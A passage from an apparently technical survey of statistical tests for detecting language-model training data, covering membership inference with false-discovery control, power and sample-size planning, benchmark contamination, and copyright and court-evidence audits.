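comparison texts. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, derive this rule, with k as the number of members that an auditor could detect if she knew the exact distribution of non-member scores. For 10,000 documents and a q of 10%, she needs about 100,000 comparison texts if one member is detectable, 1,000 if 100 are, and only 20 if half the collection is. Bonferroni at the same level would need about 100,000 in every case.

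### A framework for all three claims

Niu and colleagues' November 2026 framework combines these methods. It covers all three claims and uses three separate sets of texts with known membership.

1. Split each document into chunks and compute several membership scores for each chunk.
2. Combine the scores into one number with a logistic regression, trained on a fitting set of members and non-members.
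3. Rank each chunk among chunks from a base set of non-members, which gives a p-value for the chunk.
4. Combine the chunk p-values into a document score.
5. Rank that score among the scores of a calibration set of other non-members, which gives a p-value for the document.

Step 4 uses the Cauchy combination, which averages a transformed version of the J chunk p-values:

T = (1/J) × Σ cot(πpⱼ)

The cotangent is 0 for a p-value of 0.5, about 318 for 0.001 and about −318 for 0.999. Suppose a paper has eight chunks, one with a p-value of 0.001 and seven with 0.5. T is then 39.8, far above the typical value of zero. If the auditor averaged 1 − p instead, the paper would score 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a paper with no evidence. The combination therefore suits long documents when the model has memorized only a few passages. A chunk with a p-value near 1 can cancel a strong one, so Niu and colleagues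 clip extreme p-values to limit their effect.

If the chunk p-values were independent and uniform, T would follow a standard Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, and a T of 39.8 would have a p-value of 0.008. Chunks from one paper share a subject and an author, so for accusations Niu and colleagues take the document's p-value from its rank in the calibration set instead of from this formula. This requires only that the documents be exchangeable.

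To test the whole collection, they convert each T to a number between 0 and 1 using the Cauchy formula and compute the energy distance

2E|U − V| − E|U − U′| − E|V − V′|

where U and U′ are the numbers for two randomly drawn suspect documents, and V and V′ are those for two calibration documents. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the suspect documents have values of 0.1 and 0.3 and the calibration documents 0.5 and 0.7, it is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1, or 0.6. A permutation test then gives the p-value. The energy test can detect a change that leaves the average untouched, but it would also reject if the suspect documents looked less like training data than the calibration documents do. An auditor should check the direction before she accuses anyone.

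For the list, Niu and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the document p-values.

### The four case studies

Three of the case studies test all three claims. The table gives the results for single documents and for lists with q at 10%.

| | Scientific papers | Synthetic textbook-style texts | Medical questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
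| Training | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, ten passes | Fine-tuning, two passes |
| Power at a 1% false positive rate | 15.6% | 15.2% | 53.5% |
| Members listed, if half the collection are members | Under 10% | Under 33% | About 75% |

The average share of false entries stayed below 10% in all of these experiments. On the scientific papers, the procedure listed only 11% to 13% of the documents even when all of them were members. No entry could have been false in that case, but the procedure sets its limits as if almost every document might be a non-member.

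Niu and colleagues also varied the calibration set for the medical records. When they filled it mostly with long answers, the procedure found more members, but the false discovery rate rose above 10% for collections in which a tenth of the records were members. The long-answer records probably had lower membership scores, which made ordinary non-members look like members by comparison.

The fourth study tests only single books, using a collection called BookTection that contains about 34 passages from each of 165 books. Niu and colleagues follow the collection's rule for labelling membership by publication date, so the 105 books published by 2021 count as members and the 60 from 2023 as non-members. They leave out books from 2022 as ambiguous.

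This labelling undermines the p-values, which are valid only if an old book absent from the training data scores like a book from 2023. Reviews and quotations could make the old book easier to predict, as with the novel from 1890. Nobody can measure the resulting false positive rate on BookTection, because it contains no old books known to be non-members. The logistic regression may also learn to recognise a book's age instead of its membership, and some of the older books may never have been in the training data.

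The comparison set is also small, so even if all 60 recent books were used for calibration, no p-value could be below 1/61. If an auditor tested the 105 older books with q at 10%, the limits for the first 17 ranks would all be below 1/61, so she would list either no books or at least 18.

### When exchangeability holds only approximately

Niu and colleagues measure how far the scores are from being exchangeable by δ, the most that any event's probability can differ between the real distribution of the scores and an exchangeable one. They prove that the false positive rate is at most α + δ and the false discovery rate is at most q + δ.

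The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for large collections, because δ refers to all the scores jointly. Suppose the non-members in a suspect collection have losses that average 0.022 lower than those of the comparison texts, for reasons unrelated to training, and losses have a standard deviation of 0.5. For a single suspect document, δ is at most about 0.02. But with 10,000 non-members on each side, a 5%-level test comparing average losses would detect the difference about 93% of the time. The same test would reject at most 5% of the time under exact exchangeability, so δ must be at least 0.88. The actual false discovery rate could still be close to 10%, but the theorem no longer provides a useful bound on it.

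### Other methods

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, try to recover the power that the standard procedure loses when many documents are members. They estimate the share of members and multiply every p-value by one minus that share. In the example with ten documents, an estimate of 40% would lower the sixth p-value from 0.080 to 0.048, below its limit of 0.06, so the list would grow to six documents.

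The share of non-members is estimated from the p-values near 1. Non-members' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while members rarely have high ones. Among 1,000 non-members, about 50 would have p-values above 0.95. If only 30 of 1,000 tested documents do, roughly 60% of the 1,000 are non-members. Liu and colleagues refine this idea by estimating the density of p-values at exactly 1.

On WikiMIA, with a target error rate of 10%, the standard procedure found at most 1.7% of the members across nine combinations of model and score, and the new method found at most 5.9%. With a target of 50%, which would be far too lax for a lawsuit, the new method raised the power in one case from 52% to 86%. It also controlled errors better than an earlier method that compares each text with synthetic copies: with a target of 5%, the new method's observed error rate was 4.9% and the earlier method's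 was 13.1%.

The guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of documents grows, whereas Bates and colleagues prove that a simpler correction of the same kind works for any number of documents. A poor comparison set also does more damage with this method. If non-members in the suspect collection are easier to predict than the comparison texts, few of them have p-values near 1. The method then overestimates the share of members and shrinks p-values that were already too small. The WikiMIA experiments can't reveal this problem because the non-members in the calibration and test sets both come from recent articles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a large difference between the two sets could invalidate the guarantee.

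*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIAFdR, which trains surrogate models to imitate the suspect model and calibrates scores on them. Its adjustment of the p-values is equivalent to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In one test on an image classifier, half the images were non-members and the target false discovery rate was 15%. The observed rate of 14.5% met the target but exceeded the 7.5% maximum implied by the paper's theorem. A likely reason for the excess is that the calibration scores come from the surrogates and the test scores from the suspect model, so the two need not be exchangeable.

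*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) limits the false positive rate for each record, not the false discovery rate of a list. Its method, PL-MIA, compares a record's likelihood ratio with those of many non-members, turns each difference into a p-value and merges the p-values using the Cauchy combination. PL-MIA takes its threshold from the Cauchy formula, so it needs no separate calibration set. The formula is only approximate because the p-values all depend on the same record's score, but the actual false positive rates on three image datasets were below the stated ones.

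With 254 reference models, PL-MIA detected 16.8% of the members of CIFAR-100 at a false positive rate of 0.01%. In the example with 10,000 documents, a test with these rates would flag about 17 members and one non-member. With four reference models, PL-MIA detected almost no members at the same false positive rate. Niu, Yun and colleagues tested it on images and tables. Few auditors could afford to train hundreds of reference models for a large language model.

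### Tests that nobody counts

An auditor may run more tests than she reports. Suppose she tries five scores with four prompt formats on the same collection and reports only the combination with the lowest p-value. If the 20 tests are independent and the null hypothesis is true, there is a 64% chance that at least one p-value is below 0.05. The chance is lower when the scores are related, but readers can't correct for tests they don't know about.

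She can also distort a list by removing documents after seeing the results. If she drops the example's four documents with the highest p-values, the limits for the remaining six rise to multiples of 0.10/6. All six are now on the list, although their p-values have not changed.

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to write down a fixed plan and deposit it with someone independent before scoring the suspect documents. The plan specifies the model, the score, the prompts, the comparison set, the threshold and the full list of documents. The guarantees of Niu and colleagues similarly require the scoring rule to be final before calibration begins.

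A tester who doesn't know which score will work can split the documents into two halves, try all the candidate scores on the first half and run only the best one on the second. This leaves fewer documents for the final test. A permutation test can use all the documents if the tester repeats the whole search, including the choice of the best score, for every relabelling.

### Audits that stop early

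Querying a commercial model costs money, so an auditor may prefer to test documents in batches and stop as soon as the result is significant. Stopping this way raises the false positive rate. If she runs a standard two-sided test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, she rejects a true null hypothesis about 19% of the time.

E-values let an auditor stop testing whenever she likes. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against it. It works like the winnings from a fair bet. Suppose she has matched pairs of texts, and a coin flip decided which text in each pair was available to the developer. She starts with $1. For each pair, she multiplies her money by 1.2 if the available text has the lower loss and by 0.8 if the other one does. If the developer trained on neither, the two outcomes are equally likely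 and she gains nothing on average.

The chance that her money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1/20, however many pairs she tests, so she can check after every pair and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as she has $20. If the available text has the lower loss in 60% of pairs, she needs about 150 pairs on average. A sign test with a fixed sample of 150 pairs would detect the same effect about three times in four.

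She can also choose a different stake for each pair, provided she sets it before seeing that pair's result. If she computes e-values from several scores on the same texts, the average of those e-values is also an e-value, however closely the scores are related. She can therefore try 20 scores without further correction, as long as she averages all 20 e-values.

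## Statistical power and the meaning of a negative result

If an audit finds no evidence of training, either the developer did not use the data or the test was too weak to detect that it did. The p-value does not measure the test's power, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer trained on a benchmark, and she tests at the 5% level. A negative result lowers that chance to 17% if her test has 80% power, but only to 48% if it has 13% power.

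Low power is a problem in practice. For example, Zarzecki and colleagues found that post-hoc dataset inference has too little power for datasets the size of a benchmark. Shihab and colleagues therefore ask how an auditor can estimate a test's power before running it.

### Why partial exposure is hard to detect

Suppose a model trained on a fraction α of a benchmark's questions. If P₀ is the distribution of scores on unseen questions and P₁ the distribution on seen ones, the score of a randomly chosen question follows the mixture

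Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

Suppose the score records only whether the loss on a question is below some limit, which is true for 20% of unseen questions and 40% of seen ones. If α is 0.1, it is true for 22% of the whole benchmark, so the auditor has to distinguish 22% from 20%.

With 100 questions, she should expect 22 low losses instead of 20, but the number varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4. The difference is half a standard deviation, which gives a power of about 13%. With 2,500 questions, she should expect 550 instead of 500, with a standard deviation of 20. The difference is 2.5 standard deviations, which gives a power of about 80%. Power rises because the expected difference grows in proportion to the number of questions m, while the chance variation grows only in proportion to √m.

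To extend this to any kind of score, let r be the probability of a score under P₁ divided by its probability under P₀. Shihab and colleagues use ρ to measure how much the scores of seen and unseen questions differ, where ρ² is the average of (r − 1)² over unseen questions. In the example, r is 2 for a low loss and 0.75 otherwise, so ρ² is 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.25 and ρ is 0.5. The product αρ√m is then 0.5 for 100 questions and 2.5 for 2,500, the same values as before.

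This product limits every possible test, for the following reason.

1. For one question, the probability of its score under the mixture, divided by its probability under P₀, is 1 + α(r − 1).
2. If the model saw none of the questions, this ratio averages 1 and its square averages 1 + α²ρ².
3. For m independent questions the ratios multiply, so the square of the overall ratio averages (1 + α²ρ²)^m, or roughly exp(α²ρ²m).
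4. If αρ√m is near zero, that average is near 1, so the overall ratio is almost always close to 1. The observed scores are then about equally probable with and without training, and no test can tell the two cases apart.

The power is at most the false positive rate plus ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1). With 100 questions, this limit is 32%. When the signal is weak and the sample is large, the best achievable power at the 5% level is lower, about Φ(αρ√m − 1.645), which gives the 13% in the example.

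The limit does not apply if seen items sometimes produce results that unseen ones never do, because ρ is then infinite. For example, if a model recites a long random string even once, that is enough to show it was trained on the string. If a few items in a large collection stand out strongly, a higher criticism test can also have more power than a test based on the average.

### Efficacy and sample size

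An auditor rarely knows the full distributions P₀ and P₁, but she can measure how well a particular score separates them. Shihab and colleagues define the score's efficacy as

e = |mean for seen items − mean for unseen items| / standard deviation for unseen items

Efficacy can never exceed ρ. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, an efficacy of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.64.

The average score of a partly seen benchmark differs from that of an unseen one by αe√m standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects at 1.645 standard errors, and 80% power requires a further 0.841, so the auditor needs

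m = (2.486 / (αe))²

The auditor needs an m of about 2,500 when α is 0.1 and the efficacy e is 0.5. Halving α to 0.05 quadruples m to about 9,900, and halving e instead has the same effect.

This calculation treats the average score of unseen items as known. If she estimates it from a comparison set as large as the benchmark, she needs about 4,900 items in each. With fewer than about 2,500 comparison items, no number of benchmark items would be enough.

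The table gives the smallest share of seen items that a test can detect with 80% power, again assuming the average for unseen items is known.

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Not even 100% | Not even 100% | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | Almost 100% | 45% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

Pretraining can leave a much weaker signal than any of these. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the loss dropped by 0.022. With a standard deviation of 0.5 between documents, this gives the plain loss an efficacy of 0.044. The auditor would need about 3,200 documents if the model had seen all of them, and about 320,000 if it had seen a tenth of them. A good reference model would reduce these numbers.

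Asking the same question many times does not increase m. Repeated answers can make the score for that question more precise, which may raise the efficacy, but they give no information about whether the model saw the other questions. Suppose the auditor collects 25 answers to each of 100 questions and treats them as 2,500 independent items. If the answers to a question always agree, her standard error is five times too small, and a test at a nominal 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis 37% of the time. Near-copies of a question cause the same problem.

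### Predicted and actual power

Shihab and colleagues measured efficacy on one part of their data and used it to predict the power of a permutation test on the rest. Across six combinations of model and text source, the predictions explained 83% to 98% of the variation in power, with an average error of 3 to 11 percentage points. Between 20% and 90% power, where planning matters most, the average error was 6 to 25 points. Members and non-members came from different collections, so the experiment tested predictions of power rather than the detection of training.

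They then created cleaner comparisons by randomly splitting 1,400 texts from Wikipedia or a news collection and continuing to train a small model on one half. Nine of the twelve combinations of model and source passed their validity checks. For each of the nine, they used the sample-size formula to find how many items would give 80% power when a fifth were members. The actual power was lower in every case, ranging from 1% to 74%.

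Poor measurement of efficacy was probably not the main cause, because efficacy changed little between the two parts of the data in three similar experiments. The signals here were strong, and the formula recommended only 14 to 72 items. The formula relies on a normal approximation and ignores the extra variation from seen items, and both simplifications are least accurate in small samples. Shihab and colleagues did not isolate the cause. In another experiment with weaker signals, the formula recommended 208 to 371 items, and the test reached 80% power at 256 or 512, the nearest sizes they tried. The figure of 2,500 is therefore best treated as a rough minimum.

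They replace the formula with a planner that simulates audits. It assembles artificial audits from the scores of known members and non-members, runs the actual permutation test on each, and looks for the smallest sample size that reliably gives 80% power. It then checks this size on scores it has not used, and increases it by half or doubles it if necessary. For eight of the nine combinations, the planner recommended 30 to 120 items, and the power on new data was 79% to 92%. It gave no recommendation for the ninth, where the formula had suggested 22 items and the power was 1%.

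### Exact copies, paraphrases and shuffled words

How well a test works also depends on the form in which the model saw an item. Shihab and colleagues continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on general text mixed with questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, including each question four times. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same general text in the same order, without the questions. They repeated this with five random seeds.

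For each pair of models, they measured the difference in score between the inserted and held-out questions, then subtracted the same difference in the clean model.

| What the training data contained | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrased question with the same answer | 0.70 |
| Question with its words shuffled | 0.44 |
| Answer only | −0.01 |

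If these effects carry over to an audit, detecting paraphrases takes about twice as many items as detecting exact copies, and shuffled text takes about five times as many. The comparison is approximate because only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed the quality checks, so the paraphrase models saw fewer items. The answers alone gave a weak signal, with an efficacy of 0.19. The clean model showed the same difference, so an auditor without that model would have mistaken the signal for an effect of training.

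### A lower bound on the share of seen items

A negative result would be easier to interpret if the auditor could also estimate α. Shihab and colleagues give a lower bound on α that is valid with 95% confidence for any score between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution. They take the difference between the average scores of the suspect and clean items, subtract a margin for sampling error, and divide by the largest plausible difference between seen and clean items.

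The bound is valid but too loose to use. With 512 suspect items and 250 clean ones, the margins add up to 0.17. Seen and clean items differed by only 0.11 to 0.26 on average, so if a fifth of the suspect items were seen, the expected difference would be at most 0.05. The bound was zero in every experiment. An auditor would need roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group to establish that 10% to 20% of the suspect items were seen. A bound of zero therefore provides no information about whether the model was trained on the suspect items, although a bound above zero would be good evidence that it was.

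### Four validity checks

The power calculation is only as good as the comparison between seen and unseen items. Shihab and colleagues require four checks.

- **Blind separation.** A classifier that sees only the text must not be able to separate the two groups.
- **Clean items stay clean.** Unseen items must have similar scores in the contaminated model and in one trained without the suspect items. If they do not, training on some items has changed the model's behaviour on others.
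- **Stable distributions.** The score distributions of seen and unseen items must stay about the same when the share of seen items changes.
- **Independent items.** The auditor must count near-copies, paraphrases and repeated answers as one item.

The second and third checks allow a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of up to 0.15 between distributions. For normal scores, this corresponds to a shift of 0.38 standard deviations. In the example with α at 0.1 and e at 0.5, the auditor is looking for a shift of only 0.05, so a model could pass the checks with a bias more than seven times that size. Audits that look for weak signals need stricter limits.

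### Positive controls

To measure how well her test detects training data, an auditor needs a positive control, a set of texts the model is known to have seen. If the test cannot detect those, its failure to detect the suspect texts is little evidence that the model was not trained on them.

Some developers publish part of their training data. *LaRA* (2026), a study of contamination during reinforcement learning, uses 30 problems from each released model's training set as members and 30 from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition as non-members. With groups this small, a comparison of averages has 80% power only if the efficacy is at least about 0.64, even though the model has seen all 30 members. The two groups also come from different sources, so they would first have to pass the blind-separation check.

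An auditor can also use models built for this purpose. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. It randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times, and trained matching models without the insertions. An auditor can therefore measure how her test's power depends on repetition. Power also depends on the choice of score. For Wikipedia passages that appeared four times, the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens showed a significant effect, but a measure of verbatim recall showed none until passages appeared 16 times.

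The auditor can also make her own control by training a copy of an open model on a random half of some comparable texts. This probably overestimates her power if the developer used the suspect texts early in pretraining, because her copy was trained on its texts much more recently. A control should match the suspect texts in repetition, timing and form. For example, detecting a speech that appears on thousands of websites is weak evidence that she could detect an obscure report.

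For a closed model, outsiders usually have no suitable controls. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that without them, they cannot determine either the efficacy or the share of seen items unless they make further assumptions. The auditor can still report what her test would have detected if the efficacy had been, say, 0.25 or 0.5.

### How later training weakens the evidence

In the Hubble experiments, a model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training showed no measurable memorization by the end. A model that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than one that saw them throughout training. The same number of copies also had less effect in a larger training set.

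In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues inserted four copies of each question from four benchmarks into OLMo-7B's training data. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After they continued training for 13% of the remaining run, 87% of the gain had disappeared. In a much smaller model, even 144 copies had no measurable effect on accuracy after enough further training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant after a similar amount of further training.

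A benchmark score can become inflated even after this forgetting, because further training can bring the advantage back. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of two test sets, one of mathematics problems and one of programming tasks, into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After further training on separate, uncontaminated problems of the same kind, the contaminated models led by more than 2 percentage points in nearly every case, and by up to 4.

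These gaps are small. The mathematics test has 1,319 questions, so the margin of error for a single comparison is 3 to 4 points, not including variation between training runs. The evidence for an effect is mainly that the gaps consistently go in the same direction. If the effect is real, an audit of the model before its final training stages could miss contamination that later raises its score.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to practice questions, can also hide earlier contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Several methods could initially detect that a model had trained on benchmark questions with worked solutions. After reinforcement learning on other questions, detection became much less reliable, but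 most of the inflation in the benchmark scores remained. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that likelihood-based methods also become unreliable when the model saw the questions during reinforcement learning itself.

When models that could already reason well were contaminated at the end of training, most methods performed close to chance. Wang and colleagues found that these models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen. This spillover violates the second validity check and leaves little detectable difference between members and non-members. In the Hubble models, by contrast, training on test questions mostly did not improve performance on other questions from the same test.

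Pooling questions can make up for weak detection only if the benchmark is large enough. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.18, so around 200 questions would be enough if the model had seen all of them and the average for unseen questions were known. But reasoning benchmarks are often much smaller. AIME, for example, has only 30 problems a year.

A developer who wants to hide contamination can exploit these weaknesses, for example by rewording the questions. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence against contamination when the developer has a motive to conceal it than when the developer might have included the data by accident. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release more intermediate checkpoints, which would let auditors test a model before later training weakens the evidence.

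## Audits of benchmarks, copyrighted works and hazardous material

Benchmark users, publishers and safety inspectors can all run the same kinds of test, but they need the results to support different claims.

| | Benchmark | Copyrighted work | Hazardous documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim at issue | Training on the questions inflated the score | The developer trained on this work | The developer's filter kept the documents out |
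| Natural null hypothesis | The model did not train on the questions | The developer did not train on the work | At least a stated number of the documents got through |
| Comparison data | Held-out or newly written questions | Books from after the training cutoff, unpublished drafts | Similar restricted documents that were never online |
| Cost of wrongly reporting training | Users dismiss an honest score | An innocent developer faces a lawsuit | The developer retrains a model for nothing |
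| Cost of missing it | Users overrate the model | An author loses a valid claim | A dangerous model passes as safe |
| What evidence of training leaves open | Whether the score is too high | How the developer got the text, and whether the use was lawful | Whether the model can give dangerous help |

To support a developer's claim that its filter removed hazardous documents from the training data, an inspector has to reject the null hypothesis that some got through. This is the reverse of the usual null hypothesis, that the model was not trained on the documents. If she used the usual one and her test found nothing, the result would not confirm the claim, because the test may have had little power.

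### Testing for an inflated score

Training on a benchmark can leave little lasting gain in a model's score. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment, further training erased most of the advantage. A score can also be too high without any training on the questions, for example if someone builds many versions of a model and publishes only the one that happens to score best. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) therefore defines contamination by its effect, calling a model contaminated if, relative to other models, it does significantly better on a benchmark than on a similar reference benchmark.

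Their test has four steps.

1. Choose or write a reference benchmark.
2. Run about 20 other models on both benchmarks, and fit a smooth curve that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the reference.
3. Subtract the suspect model's predicted score from its actual score.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with resampled models and questions, which gives a p-value for the null hypothesis that the true excess is zero or less.

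In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The original benchmark is harder, so the curve predicts a score of 37%. The model actually scores 72%, which is 35 percentage points above the prediction.

The meaning of an excess depends on the reference benchmark. If the reference rewords the same questions, the model has probably memorised the wording. If it contains new questions of the same kind, the model has learned particular questions. A different benchmark on the same subject can also reveal that a model has learned only one benchmark's style, but other differences between the two benchmarks then affect the result more. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its score on MathQA predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the answer format caused the gap, because models can write out their reasoning on GSM8K but must choose an answer immediately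 on MathQA.

The test's power was measured on 61 models fine-tuned on benchmark questions or rephrased versions of them. With new questions as the reference, the test detected 60 of the 61 (98%). The best method that looks for traces of the questions themselves detected 71%, even with thresholds tuned on questions known to be unseen. The estimated excess closely matched the true gap between seen and unseen questions. All 61 models were contaminated, so these results do not give a false positive rate.

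If the reference models are contaminated too, the curve predicts too high a score and the test underestimates the excess. A rejection also doesn't establish that the developer trained on the questions. This uncertainty hardly matters to someone choosing between models, but it would matter for an accusation of cheating.

### Soft contamination

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied semantic duplicates, which are training texts that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They used an embedding model, which represents each text as a vector, to find the texts most similar to each question, and a language model to judge whether those texts were duplicates.

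Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. Standard methods for removing test questions from training data mostly look for shared strings, and none caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider these shares lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample, although a second model then reviewed its positive verdicts. If just 1% of non-duplicates passed both models, 63% of problems without a duplicate would still have at least one false match among 100 candidates. The true share for CodeForces could therefore be lower than 76%.

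The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers had reported the model's score on this benchmark and have since corrected the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark, then testing it on both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The ranges cover different ways of generating semantic duplicates.

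| Benchmark | Duplicates | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | Exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Semantic | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP | Exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

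On MuSR, the model improved as much on unseen questions as on seen ones, but not on the control. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. The evidence that it is shallow is weak, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the control and might not have shown an improvement there anyway. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised scores on the control more than on the benchmark.

In a more realistic experiment, they fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by semantic duplicates of half of MuSR. Each question in that half had four duplicates, the rate they had estimated for a typical MBPP problem. After ten passes, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The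 search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the result applies to benchmarks duplicated as often as MBPP.

They compared the two versions of each model with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, paired by question. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its share of correct answers was often close to 0% or 100%. Most differences between the versions were therefore small and a few were very large, which makes a t-test unreliable. However, the Wilcoxon test assumes that the questions are independent. If one training run produces a better model by chance, accuracy rises on many questions at once, and the test can give a significant result even if the duplicates had no effect.

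Gains on unseen questions can make the other tests miss contamination. A test that compares seen questions with held-out ones could find no difference on MuSR, although both scores are inflated by 20 points. ConStat would have the same problem if it used new questions of the same kind as its reference, so the auditor would need to use a different benchmark.

*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tables of data with a multiple-choice quiz, in which the model fills in hidden cells or picks the real row from five candidates. McNemar's test then compares the model's answers with random guesses, counting only the questions that exactly one of the two gets right. If only the model is right on 40 questions and only the random guess is right on 20, the p-value is about 0.007.

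Silvestri and colleagues found contamination in four of eight public datasets, but their null hypothesis is that the model does no better than random guessing. One dataset is the Titanic's passenger list, and a model that has read about the disaster may know that women in first class usually survived. It could beat random guessing without having seen the list. The researchers consider it better evidence if the model beats stronger baselines, which use how common each value is, but those baselines still don't account for general knowledge about how the columns are related.

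### The O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books. It used 34 titles from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that offers parts of its books as free previews.

Rosenblat and colleagues used a quiz from *DE-COP* (2024), in which the model receives a paragraph from a book and three paraphrases by another model, and has to pick the original. They repeated each question with the four texts in all 24 possible orders, because models tend to favour certain positions. They averaged the share of correct answers for each book, then computed how well these averages separated books published before the model's training cutoff from later ones.

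| Model | AUC on paywalled text | AUC on free previews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The study concludes that GPT-4o recognises many of the paywalled books and that OpenAI probably trained on them deliberately. The AI Disclosures Project (2025), which released it, presented the training as fact in the headline of its press release.

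The evidence is much weaker than that. Only five of the books tested on GPT-4o came out after its cutoff, so a single unusual book could change the AUC by up to 0.2. A revised version of the study gives a confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.96 and a permutation p-value of 0.014. Multiplying the p-value by six, to correct for the six AUCs in the table, raises it to 0.084. Parts of two of the five books were available before the cutoff, but this would tend to hide an effect of training rather than create one.

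The books also differ in age, and a model may find older technical topics more familiar. Rosenblat and colleagues reply that GPT-4o mini has the same cutoff and showed almost no effect. But they also say that small models remember less text, and a small model might be worse at recognising familiar topics too. The gap between paywalled text and previews is better evidence, since both come from the same books. However, the previews consist of the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four, which tend to be more formulaic and may be harder to recognise. DE-COP's average AUC of 0.92 does not rule out an effect of age, because its test collection, BookTection, also separates members from non-members by publication date.

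Even if GPT-4o learned from the paywalled text, the quiz can't show where the text came from. All 34 books were in LibGen, a library of pirated books, and users may have pasted excerpts into ChatGPT. One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, founded the publisher, which gives him an interest in the result.

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tests models on books that were in Books3, a collection of pirated books, and on books that were not, so the comparison does not depend on a cutoff date. However, books are not chosen at random for such a collection. If popular books are more likely to be included, people will also have quoted and discussed the included books more.

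### Evidence in court

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal court held that Anthropic's use of books for training did not violate copyright law. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model. A membership test adds little when a developer's records show what it trained on, but it would matter more if the records were missing or the developer denied using the work.

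US federal courts admit expert evidence only if it is reliable. The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* lists a method's known or potential error rate among the factors to consider. According to Zhang and colleagues, nobody can establish this rate for a test of whether a commercial model was trained on a published book.

Ertan and colleagues add the difficulty that the developer may have paraphrased the texts before training. In the dispute they describe, a prosecutor presents a text and can query the accused developer's model, and a judge has to decide without seeing the training data. They argue that a test is reliable enough for this setting only if paraphrasing doesn't change the verdict.

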